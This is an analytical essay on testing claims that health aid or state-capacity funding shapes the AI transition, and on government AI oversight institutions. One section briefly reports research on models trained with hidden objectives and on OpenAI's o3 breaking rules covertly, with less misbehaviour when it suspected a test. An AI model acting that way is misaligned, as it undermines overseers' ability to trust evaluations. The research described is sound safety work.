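Either side can easily accuse the other of bias. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, and each party's supporters thought the other side was much more biased. Health charities and AI researchers would probably give similar answers about each other.

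## Whether claims about effects on the AI transition can be tested

A charity's budgets and the dates on its documents can show whether it changed its work for the sake of AI, but they can't show whether the work helps. Critics say nothing could show this, because claims like Hinchcliffe's are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them.

The charge that claims about effects on the AI transition can't be tested rests on three points. The transition happens only once, so there is no comparison case in which the Against Malaria Foundation got no money. The effect of its bed nets on the transition, if there is one, is tiny. And an advocate can say afterwards that the nets helped even if the transition goes badly, by claiming it would have gone slightly worse without them.

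Even without the other problems, the effect would be too small to test directly. Suppose we could rerun the transition as often as we liked, with a 10% risk of extinction each time, and made the $276 million Congo grant in half the runs. Suppose also that the grant lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 150,000, roughly its break-even effect. We would then need about 32 billion runs with the grant and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

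The claim that $1 million of bednets cuts the risk of extinction by 2.4 in 100 million is precise, but nobody will ever check it. The claim that global health work gives governments more room for peaceful agreements is too vague to test as it stands. Researchers could look for such an effect once somebody specifies which governments, which agreements and by when, so the second claim is not unfalsifiable, although people describe both that way.

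Old forecasts often have the same fault. Coefficient Giving's review of forecasts made ten or more years ahead notes that vague wording can make it difficult or impossible to judge whether a forecast was accurate. It quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high. Nobody could have measured that error if the forecast had said only that the world would be "crowded".

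A claim can also be true but untestable. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, point out how little we learn from a single run of history. There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, but we will never know whether the annual risk was 5% and we were lucky, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war was 28%, so the absence of one is fairly weak evidence for the lower figure.

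The same applies to the claim that bednets have no effect on the AI transition, which nobody can test either. The critics do show that any figure for the final effect comes from reasoning about causes rather than from measurement, so it matters how many of those causes we can check.

### Training regulators, step by step

Take the claim that training regulators now will improve AI oversight. Suppose a foundation offers staff at national regulators a course on judging AI companies' safety tests, starting in January 2027. It gets 400 applicants for 200 places and draws lots. The foundation could then write down something like this before the course begins:

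| Step | Date | Indicator | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials learn to judge safety tests | June 2027 | Planted errors found in an exam that graders mark blind | Trained officials find no more errors than applicants who lost the draw |
| They stay where they can use the training | January 2028 | Share still working on AI at a regulator | Trained officials leave more often, perhaps for AI companies |
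| They ask companies better questions | June 2028 | Outside experts' blind ratings of written requests | Experts rate both groups' requests the same |
| Their agencies decide differently | December 2028 | Conditions on releasing new models, with reasons | Agencies with trained staff impose the same conditions as others |
| Companies change what they do | June 2029 | Tests or safeguards added after a request | Companies had already planned the changes |
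| The AI transition goes better | None | None | None |

Only the last row is as empty as the critics say. If trained officials find no more errors than untrained ones, the course won't improve oversight in the way the foundation expects, whatever happens with AI later. Passing the exam proves much less, because every later step still has to hold.

The tests also get weaker further down the table. With 200 people in each group, the foundation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in exam marks. But agencies make decisions collectively, so the fourth step has to compare agencies, and the foundation would have to draw lots among them rather than among applicants. With 15 agencies in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is very large for a training course. Someone who expects the transition to be settled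 by the end of 2027 would get only the exam results in time.

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood 2022) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested the early steps of a similar chain. A lottery decided which deputy ministers were trained to tell causes from correlations. Trained officials scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average trained official beat 69% to 79% of the untrained ones. How much trained officials said they valued quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations, and the commissioning of randomised trials rose by 300%.

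The researchers then studied a real type of policy decision. It concerned deworming, according to *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, a paper on the trial. An account on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog says the decision came six months after the training, and that the researchers first measured how much the officials would pay for causal evidence. They also checked whether studying economics made officials less public-spirited. Trained officials were no less likely than others to choose visiting an orphanage or teaching in a poor school over hearing presentations from senior civil servants.

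This is good evidence that training can change what senior officials do and that researchers can measure the change. It's weaker evidence about AI regulators, because the officials in Pakistan learned from an established textbook, while methods for testing AI systems are still changing. Companies that want to release a product also have a reason to resist what a well-trained regulator asks for.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

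Lotteries don't help explain a single decision. For that, political scientists use process tracing, which means looking within the case for evidence that each possible cause would have left. Suppose that in 2028 a regulator makes an AI company pay for outside tests before it releases a model, and the foundation says its course was the reason. A scandal abroad or pressure from a minister might explain the decision just as well, so we start by giving the foundation's explanation a 20% chance.

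A hoop test looks for something that would almost certainly be there if the explanation were right. Here we could ask whether a trained official worked on the case. Say that there is a 95% chance of this if the course caused the decision. If it didn't, there is still a 60% chance, because the agency has plenty of trained staff. Bayes' rule tells us how confident to be after finding that a trained official did work on it:

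(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 28%

A smoking gun is evidence that we would be very unlikely to find if the explanation were wrong, but may well not find even if it is right. An example is a memo, written before the decision, in which a trained official uses a method from the course to show that the company's own tests were inadequate.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the course was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | Confidence if we find it | Confidence if we don't |
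|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained official on the case (hoop test) | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Memo using the course's method (smoking gun) | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

Failing the hoop test nearly eliminates the explanation, while passing it adds little. For the smoking gun it is the other way round.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances. The ratio is about 1.6 for passing the hoop test and 10 for finding the memo, so five independent hoop tests would together support the claim about as strongly as one smoking gun. But pieces of evidence from one case are rarely independent. If an official joined the case because she had passed the exam, and sat the exam because she had taken the course, those three facts together are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

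Because of the same ratio, either outcome of the AI transition seems to fit the claim about bednets. With the 10% risk and the break-even effect assumed above, a good outcome should raise the odds that the grant helped by less than one part in 100,000, and a bad one should lower them by less than one part in 10,000. An advocate who dismisses a bad outcome as evidence is therefore being reasonable, since it reveals almost nothing about whether the grant helped.

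The weak point of process tracing is that someone has to estimate the percentages. If a critic thinks such a memo had a 15% chance of existing anyway, because the method is in every textbook, finding it raises confidence only to 33%. A foundation that wants credit will be tempted to choose a low figure once it has seen the memo, so it would do better to ask its critics for that figure before anyone opens the file.

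Tetlock and colleagues think that neither side of the dispute over whether long-range forecasting is possible can be falsified at present, because both have so many excuses available. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how researchers protect a core of assumptions with a belt of more adjustable ones. People who value bednets for their effect on the AI transition can protect their view in the same way, by saying that the transition came too soon, that the relief reached the wrong ministries, or that another country's behaviour undid the benefit.

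Any of those excuses could be true. The proposal is for the two sides to design a study together, agree which excuses they will accept, and state in advance how likely they think each result is. Suppose the foundation gives a 50% chance that trained officials will do better by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and a sceptic gives it 10%. If the officials do that much better, the result was five times as likely on the foundation's view as on the sceptic's, and the sceptic has already agreed to take that seriously.

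### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed another approach for programmes that can't have a comparison group. His 2008 brief for ILAC, an agricultural research initiative, *Contribution Analysis*, sets out when we can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result. The programme must have a plausible theory of change, its staff must have carried out the planned activities, and the expected chain of results must have followed. Evaluators must also have examined other influences and either found that they mattered little or given them their share of the credit.

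Evaluators first decide what question about cause and effect they need to answer. They write out the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at every link, gather the existing evidence, and draft an account of what the programme contributed. Then they identify the weakest links in that account, collect new evidence on them, and revise the account, several times if necessary.

Mayne's worked example is a programme to train agricultural research organisations in planning and evaluation, and its risks readily apply to AI regulators. Organisations may adopt the new methods only partly, to impress donors. Managers may sideline the new systems if pressure for accountability fades. An organisation may also plan well but deliver poorly.

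The brief also distinguishes what a programme controls directly, such as whether the course takes place, from what it influences directly, such as how the participants behave, and what it influences only indirectly. Evaluators can sometimes measure an early step and assume the later ones follow. In a vaccination programme, they can count the vaccinations and assume immunity, because previous programmes have established that link. Similarly, they can count the children sleeping under bednets and assume fewer deaths, because we know that children who sleep under nets die less often. They can't assume an effect on the AI transition in the same way, because there has been no previous AI transition. The nearest substitutes are other large shocks, such as COVID-19, where researchers can compare countries' preparedness beforehand with their death rates.

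Contribution analysis can follow quite a long causal chain. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes an evaluation of two forestry research centres that hoped to improve forest management in six Congo Basin countries. The evaluators identified five routes by which research might have had an effect, interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies.

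However, BetterEvaluation warns that the method isn't suitable for finding out how much of a result a programme caused. This is a serious limitation here because the weight premise is about amounts. An evaluator could correctly conclude that a health programme contributed to an AI agreement, even if the contribution was a thousand times too small to outweigh the children's lives the programme saved.

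Itad's *CDC Brief contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2018) proposes adding Bayes' rule to contribution analysis to judge, without a comparison group, whether CDC, a British development investor, had helped to mobilise other investment. We can use this method to judge how confident to be that a contribution happened, but still not how large it was. Mayne does recommend a rough check on size before starting, asking whether an important contribution is plausible given the scale of the programme and of the problem, and a million dollars' worth of nets would probably fail it.

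### When early results mislead

In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that evaluators should rely on interim results at all when they judge political work. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both campaigns lasted many years, built broad coalitions and spent heavily. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but cap and trade never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck.

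They also thought that early successes could mislead. A state ballot victory may be a fluke, a minor law may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, and an early win may alert the opposition. A course for regulators could also produce a misleading early success. Trained officials might impose strict conditions on AI companies in 2028, as predicted in the table, and the companies might respond by lobbying successfully for a weaker law in 2029.

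Early failure can mislead too, because a cause may make no visible progress for decades and then succeed suddenly. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge their whole portfolio of grants over the longest feasible period, and to evaluate how well organisations adapt rather than particular projects. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together evidence from unreliable sources and relies more on experience than on formal methods.

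This is sensible advice about politics, but it makes it almost impossible to call any single grant a failure. A portfolio of grants can still be tested. Suppose a funder expects one grant in ten to change an important rule. Even if the funder is right, there is a 12% chance that none of its first 20 grants will do so, so that result wouldn't be very surprising. The chance that none of 50 will is only about 0.5%. But it takes years to see the results of 50 grants, and the people who want to value everything by its effect on AI mostly think there isn't much time.

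Their warnings also apply much less to the top of the table, because counting the errors an official found in an exam doesn't require an intelligence analyst's political judgment.

### Predicting five years or more ahead

Where donors can't get results in time, they have to rely on predictions. Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the few studies that scored political predictions over decades. In 1988 and 1997, they asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. They couldn't score the last answers until 2022.

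They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the table, "base rate" means giving every country the same forecast, equal to the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
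|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

So long-range prediction is sometimes possible. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. But border specialists gave 37% and 14%, and did no better than the other forecasters. The researchers suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while changing a border depends on politics, which is less well understood. Predicting how a healthier Congolese population would affect diplomacy seems much more like predicting border changes.

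The study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. That scale worked tolerably well for nuclear proliferation, but it can't distinguish an effect of 2.4 in 100 million from no effect.

A bigger difference between the study and claims about AI effects is that the forecasters predicted whether something would happen, while a claim about an AI effect compares two predictions, one with the project and one without it. We can observe only one of those outcomes. Suppose a donor thinks an AI treaty by 2031 has a 60% chance with a health programme and a 59% chance without it. Border specialists were wrong 24% of the time when they called a change more likely than not. Even if forecasters did much better on treaties, we could learn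 very little from their record about that one percentage point.

The AI transition may also be the kind of shock that good forecasters miss. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for other forecasters. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Similarly, predicting a health ministry's behaviour in 2031 from its past behaviour assumes that nothing drastic will happen first, which is an odd assumption for someone who expects transformative AI by then.

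### Whether direct AI work is any easier to test

People who defend indirect work can reply that the effect of alignment research on the transition can't be observed either, since nobody will see the transition both with and without a particular paper. A commenter on *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argued more generally that feedback on a project's short-term results doesn't help us predict the size of its long-term effects, or even whether they are good. The commenter also thought that people who care about the far future hadn't taken this problem seriously enough in the projects they favor.

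The reply is correct about the last row, but projects differ in how many steps they need to reach it and how many of those steps anyone can check. For an alignment method to help, it must work on today's AI systems and keep working on more capable ones, and companies must use it. For bednets to help through diplomacy, they must reduce malaria, this must free up money or attention in the health ministry, and the government must use what is freed for diplomacy. The diplomacy must then lead to an AI agreement, and the agreement must restrain companies. In both cases, the result must also lead to a better transition.

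Suppose we know how strong the tested links are, but each untested link could have anywhere from a 20% to an 80% chance of holding. With two untested links, the chance that the whole chain holds is uncertain by a factor of 16. The bednets' chain still has five untested links once we know that nets reduce malaria, so its chance of holding is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000.

AI researchers can also build tests with a known right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which couldn't examine the model's internals or its training data, failed. The hidden objective was artificial, so the teams might do worse with one that arose by accident. Still, it's hard to think of an equivalent experiment for testing how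 bednets or diplomacy affect the AI transition.

Even good feedback can be misleading. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that a new training method had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and this awareness itself reduced rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Outsiders also cannot always see the feedback, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

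Direct AI work also includes lobbying for AI laws, and everything in Teles and Schmitt applies to that lobbying. A campaign for an AI treaty may be harder to evaluate than a course for regulators, even though the campaign is more obviously about AI. Counts of nets and malaria cases can't test the Congo grant's AI effect. But a funder who cares about that effect could at least test the first doubtful link by paying someone to find out whether health ministries in districts with fewer cases have more money left over.

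Donors can sometimes skip the untestable step when the options they are comparing would help in the same way. For example, a foundation choosing between training regulators and paying for more of them expects both to improve oversight. It can compare how many serious errors in companies' safety tests regulators would find per dollar under each option. It doesn't need to estimate how much better oversight is worth to the AI transition, because that value counts equally for both. Donors can't compare bednets with alignment research this way because the two have no such measure in common.

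## State capacity as preparation for transformative AI

A foundation that wants better AI oversight can train regulators or pay for more of them. It could also try to make the whole government work better, on the theory that a state that collects taxes and runs hospitals well will cope better with AI too. This is the idea behind funding state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. Besley and Dann, of the London School of Economics, define it a little more narrowly, as a state's lasting ability to implement policies that bring benefits and services to households and firms.

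Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so they use proxies. A standard proxy is tax revenue as a share of GDP, because governments need money for most of what they do. Others are the World Bank's index of how people perceive public services and the State Fragility Index, which covers a state's ability to provide essential services and cope with shocks. All of these measure how well governments do tasks they have done for decades. The US government collects trillions of dollars in tax but gives only $10 million a year to the centre that tests new AI systems, so its rating on such measures is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous AI system.

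### Noticing, deciding, acting and enforcing

Capacity for the AI transition has at least three ingredients. General administrative competence means hiring, buying and coordinating without long delays. AI-specific expertise means having staff who can tell a dangerous system from an ordinary one. Legal authority is the power to demand information from a company, or to stop it from releasing a model. Suppose an AI company's unreleased model breaks into other companies' computers. A government would need all three to respond:

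| Step | Administrative competence | AI expertise | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The report reaches the right office | Staff recognise that the incident is serious | The company has to report it |
| Decide | Agencies know who is in charge | Staff can predict which responses would work | Officials know what they may order |
| Act | The government can bring in outside help within days | Staff can check the company's proposed fix | An agency can restrict the model |
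| Enforce | Inspectors turn up and cases reach court | Inspectors can tell whether the company complied | Courts can impose penalties |

This happened to OpenAI in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on American science and technology policy, points out that neither California's nor New York's AI transparency law would have required the company to disclose the incident. Hiring more experts wouldn't have solved that problem, because the company still wouldn't have had to tell them about the incident.

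A response needs all four steps to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of their chances. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing a danger in time, a 60% chance of then deciding well, a 70% chance of acting on the decision and a 20% chance of making the company comply. The response then works only 6.7% of the time. Raising the chance of compliance by 20 percentage points would double that to 13.4%, while raising the chance of noticing by the same amount would increase it only to 8.4%.

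General reform is more like adding five points to every step, which gives 10.4%. That is worse than adding 20 points to the weakest step, but better than the 9.9% average from adding them to a step picked at random. So general capacity is a reasonable hedge for people who can't predict where the government will fail.

### Watney's case for general capacity

Caleb Watney recently joined Coefficient Giving as head of public policy, and is building a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to manage the AI transition. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* starts from his doubt that anyone can write the right rules in advance. Two or three years ago, he says, people in AI safety agreed that developers should include alignment research in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can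 also teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law written under the earlier consensus could have required developers to make this mistake.

Watney concludes that it is most useful to build institutions that can learn and change course. He thinks this helps with much more than AI because "good outcomes are correlated". A government whose officials respond quickly when AI exposes weaknesses in computer networks is also more likely to streamline clinical trials for drugs that AI designs. Both tasks require legal authority, flexible funding, technical staff and the ability to carry out decisions. He adds that a capable institution wouldn't accidentally leave a loophole in its semiconductor export controls open for months.

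He also argues that failure in one field can undo success in another. For example, AI companies might want to coordinate on safety but give up because they aren't sure competition law allows it. Governments and AI companies will need classified channels for sharing information, but many of the best researchers were born abroad, and the US has no quick way to give them security clearances. A donor who funded only AI policy work would miss both problems.

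These examples are a better argument than the correlation. Rich, stable countries tend to have good tax offices and good hospitals, but that doesn't mean improving the tax office improves the hospitals. A donor needs to know whether gains in one field carry over to another. Watney offers some evidence that they do. For example, a congressional staffer who worked on visas was crucial to a science reform a year later. But the gain that carried over was a contact, which helps people who lobby the government more than it helps the government itself.

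Watney also oversees his employer's Abundance and Growth Fund, so Gregory Lewis would be suspicious of his convenient conclusion that economic reform and AI policy need the same institutions. However, most of the institutions Watney wants to build are specific to AI, including independent auditors for AI companies, a body to investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and an observatory that would spend heavily on computing to find out how dangerous the best models can be. These proposals clearly depend on his concerns about AI, but they also make the essay a weaker case for funding general reform than its argument about correlated outcomes suggests.

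### Did capable states do better against COVID-19?

If general capacity protects a country against shocks it didn't foresee, the protection should have been visible in 2020. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) looked for it in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for conditions such as altitude, season, population density and national income, and fatality rates (deaths per infection) for age, body weight and other health risks, as well as income. They then compared the adjusted rates separately with each of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

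Preparedness scores from the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's evaluations had no meaningful link with infection or fatality rates, and neither did the parts of those scores that cover detection and response. Government effectiveness and state fragility had no statistically significant link with either rate. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored poorly on preparedness and health care but kept both rates low.

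Trust predicted infections much better. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries where people trusted the government. Low corruption had a smaller but still significant link to fewer infections. None of the three was linked to the fatality rate, so trust may help prevent infections without helping people survive them.

| If every country had at least Denmark's level of | Global infections would fall by | Plausible range |
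|---|---|---|
| Trust between people | 40.3% | 24.3% to 51.4% |
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7% to 17.8% |

The first figure corresponds to a drop in infections from 433 per 1,000 people to about 259. Both figures hold only if trust causes the difference, which Bollyky and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to show. Some of the trust surveys date from after the pandemic began, so governments may have earned trust by handling it well. Low trust between people tends to go with corruption and inequality, so it's hard to tell which of them matters. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with both kinds of trust included.

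The lack of a link with government effectiveness is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers removed the influence of national income from infection rates, but not from the measures they then compared with those rates. Rich countries usually have more effective governments, so this probably hides part of whatever effective governments achieve. If income and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.8, the researchers' method would show only 36% of the true link. Because they tested 28 measures, they also had to set a strict threshold for significance, which a link that small could easily fail to meet. Weak governments also often count deaths badly. The researchers tried to correct for this, but their estimates for such countries depend more on modelling.

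Besley and Dann defended state capacity in January 2022, before this study appeared. They were answering the claim that it couldn't matter much because countries such as the US and Britain had ranked among the best prepared and still suffered badly. They found that countries that raise more tax relative to GDP had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years). Typical outcomes for high- and low-capacity countries overlapped, but far more of the very bad outcomes were in low-capacity ones. They suggest that capacity makes a country robust, and give the British furlough scheme as an example. The government could pay people to stay at home because it already had the means to raise and distribute the money.

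Someone worried about an AI catastrophe would hope for this pattern, since protection against the worst outcomes matters more to them than a better average. But the comparison doesn't adjust for income, so the effect it attributes to state capacity includes the effects of everything else that rich countries have. Bollyky and colleagues probably adjusted too much and Besley and Dann too little, and the true effect may lie somewhere in between.

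Besley and Dann also reply that trust is itself part of state capacity. A government can achieve more with the same officials if people follow its rules without being forced to, especially in a democracy, which can't use much force. They found that higher trust was correlated with fewer excess deaths even among 22 rich democracies, though they note that generous welfare spending may contribute to both. If trust is part of state capacity, then an important part of state capacity did predict infections.

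The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help a donor decide what to fund. Watney's ingredients of a capable institution are authority, money, talent and implementation, and a ministry could have all four in a country where people don't trust each other. Trust can grow quickly in some conditions. During the Ebola epidemic, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to check on local households every day, and Bollyky and colleagues credit such efforts with rebuilding confidence in the response. Such a programme has little in common with increasing the budget for AI testing.

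AI oversight may also need less public trust than a pandemic response. Stopping a virus requires billions of people to change their behaviour, while supervising the most advanced AI means supervising a handful of companies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a proposed American reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Such a rule would depend more on technical expertise than on trust between neighbours. Trust would become important again if, say, an AI-assisted attack shut down the banks and the government had to ask everyone to stay calm.

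The failure of the preparedness scores is a more direct warning. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores missed poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. An index of AI readiness that counted national strategies and testing institutes could miss them too.

### Two testing institutes

Britain and the US have both set up small bodies to test advanced AI, and their recent histories show how much such a body depends on the government around it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department, has measured how far open models (which anyone can download) lag behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed to between 4 and 7. A government can use that figure to estimate how long it has to fix weaknesses before an ability that only a few companies control becomes available to everyone.

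The institute also has access to senior people. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the national AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day. Access doesn't guarantee influence, but good tests have little chance of affecting decisions without it.

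The American centre has had a much worse year. It has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and has stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of the centre's parent agency would fill in. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director.

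Almost nobody argues the centre should be this weak. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and previously proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested $50–100 million, and OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. Watney sees essentially no downside to funding it properly, and blames the delay on inertia and a lack of political attention.

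The extra $74 million wouldn't have to achieve much to be worth spending. At $5,000 a life, spending it on bednets would save 14,800 lives. The centre would match that if it cut the risk of everyone dying by 1.8 in a million. Nobody has measured its effect on that risk, but it could reduce it in fairly few steps. The centre finds a danger and tells an official, who asks the company to delay the model's release or fix it. The company can usually refuse, though, because the US hardly regulates the development of advanced AI.

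The centre's troubles also support part of Watney's argument. The centre had a plan and allies in industry, but it lacked a stable director, a reliable budget and a settled place in the government. These are failures of ordinary administration. If a donor pays only for AI expertise, the experts may have nobody to report to.

### Information, people and AI tools

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare to regulate without regulating much yet, an approach they call "radical optionality". Governments would require AI companies to report on their risks, protect employees who raise concerns, improve security against the theft of AI systems, and hire more experts than they currently need. The aim is to keep as many choices open as possible, since nobody knows which rules a future government will want.

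A vetoed Californian bill illustrates the case for flexible rules. It would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, while an agency with the power to define which models were covered could have updated it much faster.

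They overstate the case for spending. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. A 5% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 0.4 lives among people alive today, which wouldn't justify a large budget.

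IFP's proposals are more detailed about who should do what. The centre would be the government's hub for AI expertise and send its findings to the agencies responsible for disease, cybersecurity and finance. It would also place staff inside AI companies and agree with those companies in advance which dangers should trigger a response. IFP thinks the centre's autonomy and its direct line to a senior official matter more than its size. IFP also wants near-term policies to be worthwhile even if AI never automates AI research.

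Government experts can still fall behind companies if only the companies use advanced AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) reported that private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Scarce talent, old computer systems and slow purchasing held agencies back, and officials had little to gain from trying something new. That figure is old now, but the reasoning still applies. If AI companies can do a month's work in a day, a regulator that still needs a month for the same amount of work will always be reviewing outdated models.

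Vaintrob also thinks moving slowly now makes a dangerous rush more likely later. After a crisis, agencies might install powerful AI systems with little testing and depend on the companies they are supposed to supervise. Vaintrob therefore recommends preparing for failure as well as trying to prevent it. Independent auditors or institutions in other countries could take over some work if the US government became largely ineffective. Teams of outside experts could stand ready to join agencies in an emergency.

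### What could be ready in time

These options have very different lead times. The estimates below are rough, and assume that work starts in January 2027.

| Option | Earliest useful results | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standby teams of outside experts | Within a year | Security clearances, and a government willing to call on them |
| Reporting rule for the largest AI companies | Months after it takes effect | Getting the legal authority |
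| Larger American testing centre | One to two years | Budget, salaries and leadership |
| AI tools in the main agencies | One to three years | Data, purchasing and security rules |
| General civil service reform | Five years or more | Changes of government, and most of the obstacles above |

If AI that can replace human AI researchers arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, only the first two are likely to help much before then. Britain has an advantage because its institute already exists. A donor who expects a slower transition has more reason to fund general reform, but even Watney, who argues for such reform, says that people had a quarter of a century to build institutions for the nuclear age and that we will probably have far less.

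Training is a partial exception. The trial in Pakistan found that a course could change senior officials' decisions within six months, so general skills don't always take years to improve. But those officials already had authority and budgets, which a course can't supply.

Congress can also pass laws faster than usual after a shock. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, but within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, the US had created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and passed a major education act. Watney expects one or more such moments in AI policy, and wants detailed proposals ready before they come. A donor could fund that work now, and it would keep some of its value even if the shock came five years later than expected. But governments can later abuse laws passed after a shock. Another of Watney's examples of a fast response is the Patriot Act, which widened the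 US government's surveillance powers weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

### Competent at what?

A more capable government is better at reaching its goals, including any bad ones. Lizka Vaintrob made this point about the whole field of improving institutions while an intern at Rethink Priorities, before writing about government use of AI. Vaintrob distinguished work that makes institutions more competent, regardless of their aims, from work that takes those aims into account. The second kind either improves an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

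In Vaintrob's rough model, an institution's benefit is the quality of its aims multiplied by the quality of its decisions and by other factors, such as its power. Harmful aims count as negative, so better decisions make the result worse. Suppose a new method improves decision-making equally at ten institutions. Eight have mildly good aims and each do one extra unit of good, while the other two have very bad aims and each do five extra units of harm. The result is a net harm of two units, even though most of the institutions have good aims.

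One reply is that competence is usually good because few institutions set out to hurt anyone. Most exist to benefit somebody, and companies that pursue profit often make others richer too. A commenter added that well-meaning people may adopt new methods first, since news of them spreads through particular networks. Vaintrob found it plausible that the average institution has good aims, but worried that a few might do an overwhelming amount of harm, and doubted that good institutions would reliably adopt new methods first.

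The reply is fairly convincing for hospitals and tax offices in democracies. It is less convincing for powers over AI, where governments often have several aims at once. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government promised both to help the country's AI firms grow and to protect people from AI threats. An expert institute can tell ministers how dangerous a model is, but they may still put a promising company ahead of safety.

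Surveillance is a more serious problem because the same ability can serve opposite ends. A state that can find every worker to pay them furlough money could also find those who joined a protest. IFP recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, but also better monitoring and physical surveillance to catch spies there. Security staff who can trace a leak to a foreign agent can probably trace one to a whistleblower. IFP says policymakers should avoid creating an apparatus that people are likely to misuse, but its own recommendations show how hard that is.

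AI could also concentrate power within a government. Vaintrob warns that whoever controls an agency's AI systems could influence what they do, perhaps in ways that are hard to reverse. Parts of the state that adopt AI early could gain power over parts that don't. In early 2025 the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the military would gain most without a deliberate effort elsewhere in government. This is a good reason to include legislatures in any plan for state capacity. Watney wants Congress to have far more expertise, partly so it can oversee how the executive branch uses AI.

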